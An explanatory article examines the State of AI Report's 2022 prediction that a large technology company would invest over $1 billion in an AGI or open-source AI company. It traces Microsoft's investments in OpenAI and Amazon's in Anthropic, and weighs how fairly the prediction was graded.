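# The 2022 State of AI Report's prediction of a billion-dollar Big Tech investment in an AGI company

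## What the 2022 report predicted, and why

The State of AI Report is an annual slide report on artificial intelligence, published since 2018. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months. In the edition of 11 October 2022, the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth predicted that one of five large American technology companies would invest more than $1 billion in a company working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or in an open-source AI company. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across economically valuable work. Three months later, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, and the next edition counted the prediction as correct.

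### The authors and their grading routine

Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and holds a doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert-listings company Songkick and later the investment platform Plural, and also invests his own money in startups. They wrote the report together until 2022. Benaich says in *State of AI Report* that he has been its only author since 2023. In *Nathan Benaich*, an interview with Zeta Alpha, a company that had supplied data for the report, he recalled that both were fans of Mary Meeker's yearly survey of the internet and saw nothing like it for AI. They wanted a document that both an OpenAI researcher and a politician would find credible.

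Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report* (2022) runs to 113 slides, according to Slator's *State of AI Report Highlights*. It covers research, industry, politics and, for the first time in its own section, safety. Two doctoral students helped produce it, and six outside reviewers read it before publication.

Benaich told Zeta Alpha that the predictions are there partly to keep the report "spicy" and partly to make the authors work out where things might go. Under the rules on the State of AI Report's website, the authors make roughly ten predictions a year, each of which should be checkable within about twelve months. In the next year's edition, they grade each prediction themselves as a hit, partial or miss and give a short reason. A partial had the right direction but failed on a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or who made it. The authors advise readers to treat partials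 "with appropriate suspicion" and promise never to edit the original wording of a prediction.

Coming true late counts against a prediction. In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. In the 2022 edition, they included a bonus slide of old predictions that had come true after their deadlines, and marked this one "Yes". The official scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), still lists it as a miss.

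Both authors disclosed that they had invested in the field they were forecasting. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, an AI lab that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. A year earlier, according to Fortune's *What's big in A.I. this year* (2021), the pair had predicted that Anthropic would become "the third pole" of AGI research beside OpenAI and Google's lab DeepMind. A billion-dollar investment in Anthropic would have fulfilled the 2022 prediction and probably raised the value of Hogarth's stake.

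### The wording of prediction 5

The prediction was the fifth of nine. Its full text on the official State of AI Report scorecard is "GAFAM invests >$1B into an AGI or open source AI company (e.g. OpenAI)."

GAFAM stands for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Facebook had renamed itself Meta a year before, but the acronym kept the F. The two slides of definitions at the front of the report don't include GAFAM, which Benaich and Hogarth had also used in a 2019 prediction as a shorthand that readers would know. The group excludes Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Benaich and Hogarth separately predicted that year that Nvidia would announce "a strategic relationship with an AGI focused organisation", so a large Nvidia investment would have counted toward that prediction. The singular verb leaves some doubt about whether one member of the group had to invest more than $1 billion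 alone or whether several could pass that amount together, but the natural reading is that one is enough.

"Invests" is the loosest word in the prediction. It could mean paying cash for shares, providing cloud credits (computing time on the investor's own servers), promising a total to be paid over years, or buying the whole company. Benaich and Hogarth did not say which of these count, or whether a promise made within the twelve months is enough if the money arrives later. They probably meant something short of a purchase, because they used a different verb for takeovers in prediction 6, which has a chip startup "shut down or acquired" at less than half its last valuation. Cloud credits seem likely to count, because their own model of such a deal was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, which they listed among "compute partnerships". Tractica's *Microsoft’s OpenAI Deal Puts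 Spotlight on Access to High End AI Compute* (2019) described how Microsoft announced that investment together with a plan to develop supercomputing jointly on Azure, its cloud service.

The threshold of ">$1B" means more than $1 billion, so a repeat of the 2019 deal at exactly the same size would have fallen just short. The 2022 State of AI Report does not specify whether two or three smaller investments over the year could add up to the required sum.

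Nobody had AGI in 2022, so an "AGI company" has to mean one that aims to build it. Benaich and Hogarth defined AGI as machines that would first equal and later surpass people at every mental task with economic value, but they did not define an AGI company. Elsewhere in the deck they wrote "AGI focused organisation", "AGI Labs" and "A(G)I startups", the last of which does not separate AI startups from AGI startups. They also applied the category broadly. When they graded a 2021 prediction about a new AGI-focused company, they accepted Adept, a startup that was building AI to operate ordinary software.

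"Open source AI company" is broader still. An open-source company publishes its code or trained models for others to use, but many firms publish some of their work and sell the rest, and the prediction doesn't specify how much a company must publish to qualify. Benaich's examples in the Zeta Alpha interview were Stability AI, which had released the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Despite its name, OpenAI fits better as an AGI company, because by 2022 it kept its strongest models closed and charged for access. The two terms are joined by "or", so a large investment in either kind of company would fulfill the prediction.

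The slide's heading gives the period for its nine predictions as "the next 12 months", and the deck is dated 11 October 2022, so the investment prediction runs to about October 2023. Only the prediction on audio tools has its own deadline.

Restatements of the prediction changed its terms almost at once. *AI's Year in Review*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said "at least one of the five biggest tech companies" would invest over $1 billion in AGI "startups", in the plural, and omitted the open-source option. The five biggest companies are also not quite equivalent to GAFAM, because a ranking by size changes over time. Benaich, speaking to Zeta Alpha, recalled predicting that big companies would put "billions of dollars" into AGI companies, a higher threshold than the one in the report.

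Most of these gaps don't matter for an investment by Microsoft in OpenAI, because the acronym includes Microsoft and the prediction names OpenAI. It is still unclear how much of a promised sum counts as invested, and when.

### Why AI labs needed large partners

The predictions slide gives no arguments or probabilities. The case for prediction 5 is in the deck's industry section and is mostly about computing power.

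A lab trains a large model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, while running a huge amount of text or images through it. The computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both requires about four times the computing. No single chip can finish the job in a useful time, so thousands have to share the work and keep exchanging results over very fast connections.

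Demand for computing power had grown enormously. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times more of it than the 2012 model that made deep learning popular, according to *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report argued that such growth could not last because training is expensive, AI chips are in limited supply, and very large models cause congestion between processors. These obstacles could have counted against the prediction, but each also gave small labs a reason to seek out a cloud company, which had cash, had already bought the chips, and employed engineers who knew how to connect them. Universities mostly lacked such resources and had already fallen behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* counted 32 significant machine learning models from industry in 2022 and three from academia.

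Benaich and Hogarth expected training costs to keep rising. Their third prediction was that someone would train a leading language model on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that had shown the value of using more data relative to model size. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training a model of the same size on 14 trillion would take ten times as much computing.

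Slide 56, titled "David teaming up with Goliath: training large models requires compute partnerships", is the closest Benaich and Hogarth came to explaining prediction 5. They wrote that the hyperscalers (the operators of the largest clouds) and their smaller challengers were accumulating major partnerships with AI labs, "notably Microsoft's $1B investment into OpenAI", and added, "We expect more to come." Two places on the slide read "None yet?". On the next slide, they compared companies' chip clusters with national supercomputers, under a remark from OpenAI's Greg Brockman: "We think the most benefits will go to whoever has the biggest computer".

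The report argued that labs needed more computing power than they could pay for, that a few companies owned that computing power, and that one of those companies had already exchanged money and servers for a close partnership. This supports the direction of the prediction well, but the amount less well. A compute partnership can be an ordinary supply contract with no investment in it, and the only investment the report named on the slide was three years old and did not exceed $1 billion.

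### Evidence in the report that pointed the other way

Benaich and Hogarth also argued that AI was becoming less dependent on the large technology companies. Small labs were quickly producing open versions of what the large labs kept closed, they wrote in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (2022), and Stability AI had trained its image model for less than $600,000. "Progress is not centralized," Benaich told Kahn for the Fortune article *Big tech has not monopolized big A.I. models* (2022). If a startup could match the leaders for that amount, it is not obvious why any company would need a billion dollars.

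Image generators were much cheaper to train than the largest language models, and labs that did their research independently still relied on large companies for hardware. Kahn mentioned that Google had let EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built open language models, use Google's chips in Google's data centres for free. Benaich and Hogarth similarly said in their launch post that the infrastructure behind the open-source boom remained concentrated, above all in Nvidia's hands. The prediction's "or open source" wording is consistent with this reliance, since a popular open lab with growing computing bills was a plausible candidate for a large investor's money.

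The funding market was a more direct obstacle. Using figures from the data company Dealroom, Benaich and Hogarth projected a sharp fall in private investment for 2022:

| Worldwide investment in private companies | 2021 | 2022 (projected) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All startups and scaleups | $726.5B | $553.2B | −24% |
| Those using AI | $111.4B | $70.9B | −36% |
| Those using AI, rounds of $100M or more | $77.5B | $34.9B | −55% |
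| Those using AI, smaller rounds | $33.9B | $30.9B | −9% |

These numbers are rough. The projections for large and small rounds add up to $65.8 billion, about $5 billion less than the projected total, and "using AI" covers any company with AI somewhere in its product. Even so, it is clear enough that the biggest rounds were shrinking fastest. A single investment of $1 billion would have been nearly 3% of what AI companies worldwide were projected to raise in large rounds that year. On a slide about researchers who had left to found startups, the largest sum raised in 2022 was $580 million.

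The weak market made a billion-dollar round from venture investors unlikely, but it was much less relevant to an investment by Microsoft or Google. Venture funds had pulled back as interest rates rose, but the five GAFAM companies did not depend on them, and a lab that could no longer raise a large round from ordinary investors had more reason to accept one from a cloud company. Private valuations had not collapsed. Benaich and Hogarth put the combined value of private companies using AI at $2.2 trillion, up 16% in a year, while the value of the public ones had dropped by 29%.

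Benaich and Hogarth also wrote *State of AI Report 2022* (2022) without knowing about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, seven weeks after the report came out. Eight days before ChatGPT's release, Kahn had picked the four predictions that seemed most intriguing, and the billion-dollar investment was not one of them. It may have looked too likely to be interesting, or the others may simply have been better to write about. In the Zeta Alpha interview, about two months after the report's publication, Benaich conceded that they had not predicted a model like ChatGPT, but said that prediction five, the billion-dollar investment, was "literally happening right now".

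## How Microsoft's investment in OpenAI worked

Microsoft promised OpenAI about $13 billion in three rounds: $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Only the first was public when Benaich and Hogarth made their prediction. Much of the detail came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and accused it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission with Microsoft's help. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, noted that they are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his claims. The main financial terms are more certain because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed them in court.

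### The first two rounds

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that ran its research on Amazon's cloud. It moved to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in 2016, after Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million "compute donation" over three years. Microsoft's interest then faded, and in 2017 it turned down OpenAI's request for 10,000 servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models.

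By mid-2019, Scott had compared Microsoft's ability to train large models with Google's and "got very, very worried". OpenAI had set up a "capped profit" company under its nonprofit. This company could take investors' money but limited their returns. Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board that June to approve a $1 billion investment, according to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would have preferred the company to build its own AI.

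Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019. In return for $1 billion in cash and cloud credits, Microsoft received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an option to invest a second billion. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it gained an effective veto over major decisions, such as a merger or a change of corporate structure. These needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, thought the limit on the company's profits from the investment was so high that it hardly mattered. She expected Microsoft to profit mainly by selling computing on Azure.

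Microsoft and OpenAI closed the second round, of up to $2 billion, in March 2021 but did not disclose it until January 2023. Readers of the State of AI Report in October 2022 could therefore know about the first $1 billion, the supercomputer Microsoft had built for OpenAI and the products that used OpenAI's models, but not that Microsoft had promised up to $3 billion in total.

### From private plans to a public announcement

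Microsoft was preparing the third round by April 2022, six months before the prediction. In an internal email that month, Nadella compared the partnership to Microsoft's early work for IBM. Microsoft had supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer and later became the more powerful company in that market. Nadella did not want OpenAI to overtake Microsoft in the same way. The email became public in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer presented it at the trial, according to GeekWire.

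According to GeekWire's review of the documents, negotiations began in the summer of 2022. The two dates are consistent if Microsoft was planning the investment internally before it discussed terms with OpenAI. The investment was not yet certain. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She wrote in her notes that Altman had told staff Microsoft's leaders needed to see that figure to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

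The talks became public on 20 October 2022, nine days after Benaich and Hogarth published their prediction, when *The Information* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was in "advanced talks" to raise funding from Microsoft. The amount and the valuation were still unknown, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). OpenAI's most recent valuation, implied by a 2021 share sale, was nearly $20 billion.

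OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) was the first to report a $10 billion investment, on 9 January. Semafor's sources said that the round would include other investors and value OpenAI at $29 billion. Documents sent to prospective investors had set a target of closing the round by the end of 2022. A day later, a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2023) added that Microsoft would pay over several years and that the two companies had been discussing the deal for months.

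Microsoft and OpenAI announced the investment on 23 January 2023, calling it "multibillion" without giving a figure. The $10 billion in that day's headlines came from an unnamed person familiar with the talks. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) cited this person for a total of $10 billion over multiple years. Later evidence supports the number. Quartz, reporting on the 2026 trial, listed rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion, which add up to the $13 billion in Microsoft's financial filings.

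### What Microsoft supplied and what it received

Microsoft supplied part of the $10 billion as computing time on Azure. Two people familiar with the deal told Bass that this would make up much of its value, as in the previous investment. Computing time may cost Microsoft less to provide than the price it charges, and OpenAI can use it only with Microsoft. Semafor concluded that the deal was not "much of a gamble", because OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's cloud. Later investments in other AI labs followed a similar pattern.

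Nadella disagreed about the risk when he testified in 2026. He said Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. He added that it had also spent heavily on equipment beyond the $13 billion. Both views of the risk have some merit, because providing cloud credits takes little from Microsoft when its servers would otherwise stand idle, but much more when its own researchers are waiting to use them.

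In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell access to them through Azure, which remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the 2023 agreement also let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee.

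Accounts differ on what would have happened to the licence if OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to GeekWire's review, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. Luciano-Adams reported that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. The accounts may describe different parts of the contract, but they leave unclear how much the clause protected OpenAI.

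Microsoft was also entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, but the 2023 reports differ on how large it was. Semafor's sources said that Microsoft would take 75% until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors another 49% and the nonprofit 2%, with a limit on each investor's total profits. Bass's source said that Microsoft would get "nearly half" of the returns until OpenAI had repaid it, but may have been describing the 49% in the second stage of Semafor's version. To repay $13 billion, OpenAI would have needed about $17 billion in profits at a 75% share and more than $26 billion at 49%.

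The percentage made little difference at first because OpenAI was losing money. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, whether or not it makes a profit. The rate is 20%, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

### The $92 billion target

The most detailed evidence on the profit share is a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to its board in January 2023. The memo listed a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. The target was the most that Microsoft could receive from OpenAI's profits under the capped structure. Nadella confirmed the figures at the trial when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about the memo. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also reported them.

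Dividing $92 billion by $13 billion gives a maximum return of about seven times the money. The cap itself would also grow, by 20% a year from 2025 plus an adjustment for inflation, until OpenAI had paid the full amount. The table leaves out inflation and assumes that OpenAI pays nothing in the meantime:

| Yearly increases of 20% | Target redemption amount | Multiple of $13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | $92.0B | 7.1 |
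| One | $110.4B | 8.5 |
| Two | $132.5B | 10.2 |
| Three | $159.0B | 12.2 |
| Four | $190.8B | 14.7 |

Molo pointed out that the target would more than double in under four years, which he called "not bad." Nadella replied that the result could just as easily have been zero.

The yearly increase protected Microsoft against delay, because the longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the more it would owe. This came at the expense of the nonprofit, which was due to receive whatever remained after all the investors had reached their caps. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI would have had to earn $275 billion to pay every target in full. Microsoft's share was about a third, while the nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or 2.2%. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was worth 15 times as much as the nonprofit's. His comparison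 leaves out the profits beyond $275 billion, which were to go to the nonprofit and could have been very large if OpenAI had succeeded in building AGI.

The memo's figures confirm Semafor's report of a profit cap and show how high it was. They do not show whether Microsoft's share before repayment was 75% or nearly half, because a cap limits how much an investor receives in total, not how quickly.

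### What Microsoft has paid and earned

Ten months after the announcement, Microsoft had wired OpenAI only a fraction of the $10 billion, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*. Microsoft was releasing the funding in instalments, and a significant part of it was cloud computing instead of cash. Albergotti did not give the amount wired, but even a tenth of the total would have been $1 billion. The article came out on 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Albergotti argued that the unpaid money gave Microsoft leverage over what happened next. Altman returned within days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff.

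Microsoft's filings give firmer figures for later dates. Microsoft had funded $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment by 30 September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, and $11.7 billion by the end of that year, according to its *Form 10-Q*. Its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026 put the total at $11.9 billion, about 92% of the commitment. The first two rounds came to at most $3 billion, so OpenAI had received at least $8.9 billion of the 2023 round by then. These totals do not separate cash from computing.

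For several years, the investment reduced Microsoft's reported profits. Under the equity method, an accounting rule for large minority stakes, Microsoft must include a share of OpenAI's gains and losses in its own results. It recorded net losses of $1.5 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion the following year.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including cloud sales and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. This was nearly twice Microsoft's entire funding commitment. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts the figure for the three months to 30 September 2026 at $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. In recorded testimony, the Microsoft executive Michael Wetter had given jurors a much lower figure of about $9.5 billion for the whole relationship, which probably covered an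 earlier period or a narrower set of payments.

Hood's expectation in 2019 that the money would come from Azure has held up well so far. Not all of this revenue is profit, because Microsoft has to build and run the data centres that earn it. OpenAI also still owed $6 billion of its bills at the end of June 2026. Little of the recent revenue can be Microsoft's own investment coming back, because its funding of OpenAI rose by only $0.3 billion between September 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI must have paid most of its bills with money from customers and other investors.

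### The 2025 restructuring and the 2026 changes

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would replace the capped-profit structure with a more conventional company. It needed Microsoft's consent because of the veto from 2019. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

To convert Microsoft's capped claim on profits into ordinary shares, Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A low valuation would have favoured Microsoft, because its claim would have been a larger fraction of the company's value. A preliminary agreement in September 2025 set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%. New shares issued in the SoftBank round reduced this to about 27% by the time the restructuring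 closed on 28 October.

At OpenAI's implied value of $500 billion, a 27% stake was worth about $135 billion. This was already more than the original $92 billion target, and more than the $110 billion the target would have reached after one yearly increase. The new shares also had no cap. But the $135 billion, like the target, was not cash Microsoft had received, and it depended on the price other investors had paid.

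Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, while OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would now last until 2032, and an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division.

Further fundraising had lowered Microsoft's stake to about 25% by June 2026, but OpenAI's value had risen faster than the stake had shrunk. At the $852 billion valuation that Luciano-Adams reported in May, a 25% stake would be worth about $213 billion. Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI for the year, mostly because the restructuring had left it with a smaller share of a company with more assets. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports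 a gain of $207 million for the next quarter, compared with a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier.

The companies changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 at the same percentage, regardless of OpenAI's progress towards AGI, but are now capped. *The Information* reported that the cap was $38 billion, according to GeekWire's trial coverage.

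Musk's lawsuit left these arrangements in place. On 18 May 2026, the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed without the jury deciding whether the company had aided any breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

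## Whether the prediction deserved its grade

Benaich's *State of AI Report 2023* came out on 12 October 2023, a day after the prediction's deadline. In a table reviewing the previous year's nine predictions, Benaich marked prediction 5 "YES" and gave one line of evidence: "Microsoft invested a further $10B into OpenAI in Jan. 2023."

On an ordinary reading, the grade is correct. Microsoft belongs to GAFAM, the prediction named OpenAI as an example, and the reported sum was ten times the threshold. But neither company had confirmed the $10 billion, and Microsoft had promised to pay it over several years.

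### Stricter readings

A stricter test is to count only what the companies had confirmed, a "multibillion" investment with no figure. The prediction still passes, because "multibillion" means at least $2 billion. OpenAI's law firm also gave no figure in Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises OpenAI in Its Partnership with Microsoft* (2023), which describes a "multi-year, multibillion-dollar investment". GeekWire reported that Microsoft first disclosed the size of its commitments, $13 billion across all three rounds, in its filing for the quarter to September 2024. That was about a year after Benaich graded the prediction. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a later selection of successful predictions, cites Microsoft's own "multibillion-dollar" description as evidence instead of the $10 billion figure.

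A stricter test is whether Microsoft had provided more than $1 billion by 11 October 2023. The "fraction" of the new round that Albergotti reported five weeks after the deadline could have been 5% or 50%, and it is unclear whether his sources counted computing time that OpenAI had already used. Later totals, such as the $11.8 billion paid by March 2026 according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), do not show how much Microsoft had paid by October 2023. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on Azure throughout 2023, so the computing alone may have been worth more than $1 billion, but the public record does not show whether it was.

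Benaich used "invested" as people often do, to include money that an investor has only promised. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) states that Microsoft had invested $13 billion before 30 September 2024. The filing it cites gave $13 billion as Microsoft's total commitment, and Microsoft had still not paid all of it a year later.

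The strictest test counts only cash. If promised cash counts, the prediction passes unless computing made up at least 90% of the $10 billion. A share that high seems unlikely, but neither company has published the split. If the cash also had to arrive before the deadline, there is also too little public information to tell whether the prediction passes.

The difference between cash and computing may matter less than it seems, because a dollar that OpenAI has to spend on Azure is worth about as much to it as a dollar of Azure credit. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the agreements required the labs to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which they called "circular spending", but cautioned that not every term applied to every partnership.

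### What would have happened without Microsoft

The prediction would probably have come true without the Microsoft deal. On 25 September 2023, sixteen days before the deadline, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Amazon makes billion-dollar AI move with Anthropic* (2023). Adam Selipsky, the head of Amazon's cloud division, said in a television interview that the initial investment was $1.25 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023). Anthropic counts as an AGI company by Benaich and Hogarth's own terms, given their 2021 "third pole" prediction.

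Amazon announced an investment of "up to" $4 billion, but on a strict count only the initial $1.25 billion falls within the forecast window. Amazon had the right to add the remaining $2.75 billion by the end of March 2024, through a loan that could convert into shares, and it used that right in the last week of the month, Fortune (2024) reported. The initial $1.25 billion is still above the threshold, and unlike the $10 billion for OpenAI, an executive had confirmed it before the forecast's deadline. The coverage gives no date for the payment itself.

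| Reading | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1B promised | Pass | Pass |
| More than $1B confirmed before the deadline | Pass ("multibillion") | Pass ($1.25B) |
| More than $1B paid before the deadline | Not settled | Probable, but no payment date |
| More than $1B paid in cash before the deadline | Not settled | Probable, but no payment date |

Google's investments in Anthropic could not have replaced either of them. Google had invested $550 million earlier in 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), and made its next, larger commitment sixteen days after the deadline.

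However, Amazon's deal was partly a response to Microsoft's. The Bloomberg story by Ludlow, Day and Bass (2023), *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic*, described Amazon as playing "catch-up" in generative AI. If Microsoft had not invested in OpenAI, Amazon would have had less reason to hurry, and if it had announced its deal three weeks later, it would have missed the deadline. But Amazon was also responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released before Microsoft announced its investment. Anthropic needed computing power in any case, and it agreed to move most of its software to Amazon's cloud and train its models on Amazon's chips.

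### How much foresight it took

Benaich and Hogarth specified a group of investors, a type of company, a minimum amount and a deadline. They did so in a weak funding market, when the large technology companies appeared fairly quiet. Benaich told Perrigo (2023), in an interview for *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, that in 2022 "it didn't seem like Big Tech companies were doing all that much" and that 2023 had brought "a pretty significant snap back in the other direction".

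The report's reasoning also held up, because OpenAI and Anthropic both entered close partnerships to get computing power they could not afford alone. This makes the correct prediction more impressive than if a large company had invested in a lab for some unrelated reason.

Microsoft had already made a very similar investment in 2019. Benaich and Hogarth named OpenAI only as an example, which did not make the prediction harder to fulfill but suggests that they were extrapolating from a relationship they already knew about. Microsoft was also already preparing its next investment, as GeekWire reported from the Musk trial. There is no public evidence that Benaich or Hogarth knew about these plans, but Microsoft only had to carry them out for the prediction to come true.

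As an illustration, a simple base rate roughly indicates how surprising such a deal should have been to an outsider. About 6.8 years passed between OpenAI's founding in December 2015 and the prediction in October 2022. In that time the public knew of one investment of roughly this kind, Microsoft's in 2019, which gives a rate of 1 ÷ 6.8, or about 0.15 a year. If such deals happen at random at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−*r*), or about 14%. Adding Microsoft's second round, which was still secret in October 2022, doubles the rate and raises the chance to about 25%.

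One or two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. With one event in 6.8 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate corresponds to a yearly chance of between less than 1% and about 56%. Even that event is debatable, and excluding it would leave no public cases, because the 2019 investment was exactly $1 billion and the prediction required more.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. There were more AI labs in 2022 than in 2016, and training had become much more expensive, so a large investment had become more likely. The weak funding market lowered the odds, but by less. An outsider in October 2022 therefore had good reason to put the probability above 14%, but would have found it hard to justify near certainty.

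### Why the grade cannot measure calibration

Benaich and Hogarth did not give a probability, so we can't tell from the grade whether they were suitably confident. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who had given the investment a 25% chance would have scored (0.25 − 1)², or 0.56, while someone who had given it an 80% chance would have scored 0.04.

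| Stated probability | Squared error if the deal happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The State of AI Report's system would have given the same "YES" to a confident forecaster and a less confident one. If no company had made such an investment, it would have given both a "NO", although the confident forecaster would have made a much larger error.

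Calibration is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. Judging calibration therefore requires many predictions, each with a stated probability.

A hit rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the predictions were. State of AI Report argues on its accuracy page that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of its predictions are about specific events that rarely happen within a year. It adds that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing." This is a fair defence of prediction 5, which required a company to do something unusual. It applies less well to some of the other hits on the scorecard, such as the predictions that self-driving cars would remain largely at the research stage, that global AI governance would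 make limited progress, and that challengers would fail to dent Nvidia's market position.

### The report's record and how it grades itself

Benaich graded the nine predictions from 2022 as five hits, one partial and three misses. Across all editions, the State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

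Prediction 5 is the only hit among the four that the authors classify as investment predictions. The two misses were a 2018 prediction of more than $5 billion in Chinese and American acquisitions of European machine learning companies, and a 2023 prediction that financial institutions would launch funds to lend money for AI chips. A 2023 prediction that an AI company would have a major stock market listing was graded partially correct, because the chipmaker Cerebras had filed to go public but had not yet listed. The authors acknowledge that investment is one of their weakest subjects and say they tend to be too specific about transactions.

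Four predictions is a small sample, and the category leaves out some similar ones. The State of AI Report filed under industry a 2019 prediction that language-technology startups would together raise over $100 million, which was a hit. Its 2020 prediction that Chinese and European defence startups would raise the same amount was filed under geopolitics and was a miss.

Hogarth did not co-write the edition that graded prediction 5. In June 2023 he had become chair of the British government's AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. He then held shares in Anthropic and in Stability AI, an open-source company of the kind the prediction also covered. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold his Anthropic shares at a price calculated as of June 2023, so he did not profit from Amazon's investment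 that September. He also arranged not to gain personally from Stability AI.

Benaich was still an AI investor when he graded the predictions. In the 2023 edition, he disclosed that he had invested in some of the companies it cited, and linked to his firm's portfolio. These interests could have influenced which predictions he and Hogarth made in 2022, since investors in AI startups benefit when others expect large companies to invest in the field. They matter much less for the grade on prediction 5, which needed little judgement.

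Other grades from the same year required more judgment. Prediction 3 was that a model would be trained on ten times as much data as Chinchilla. Benaich counted it as a hit because OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 9.3 times Chinchilla's total, though he noted, "We don't know for sure".

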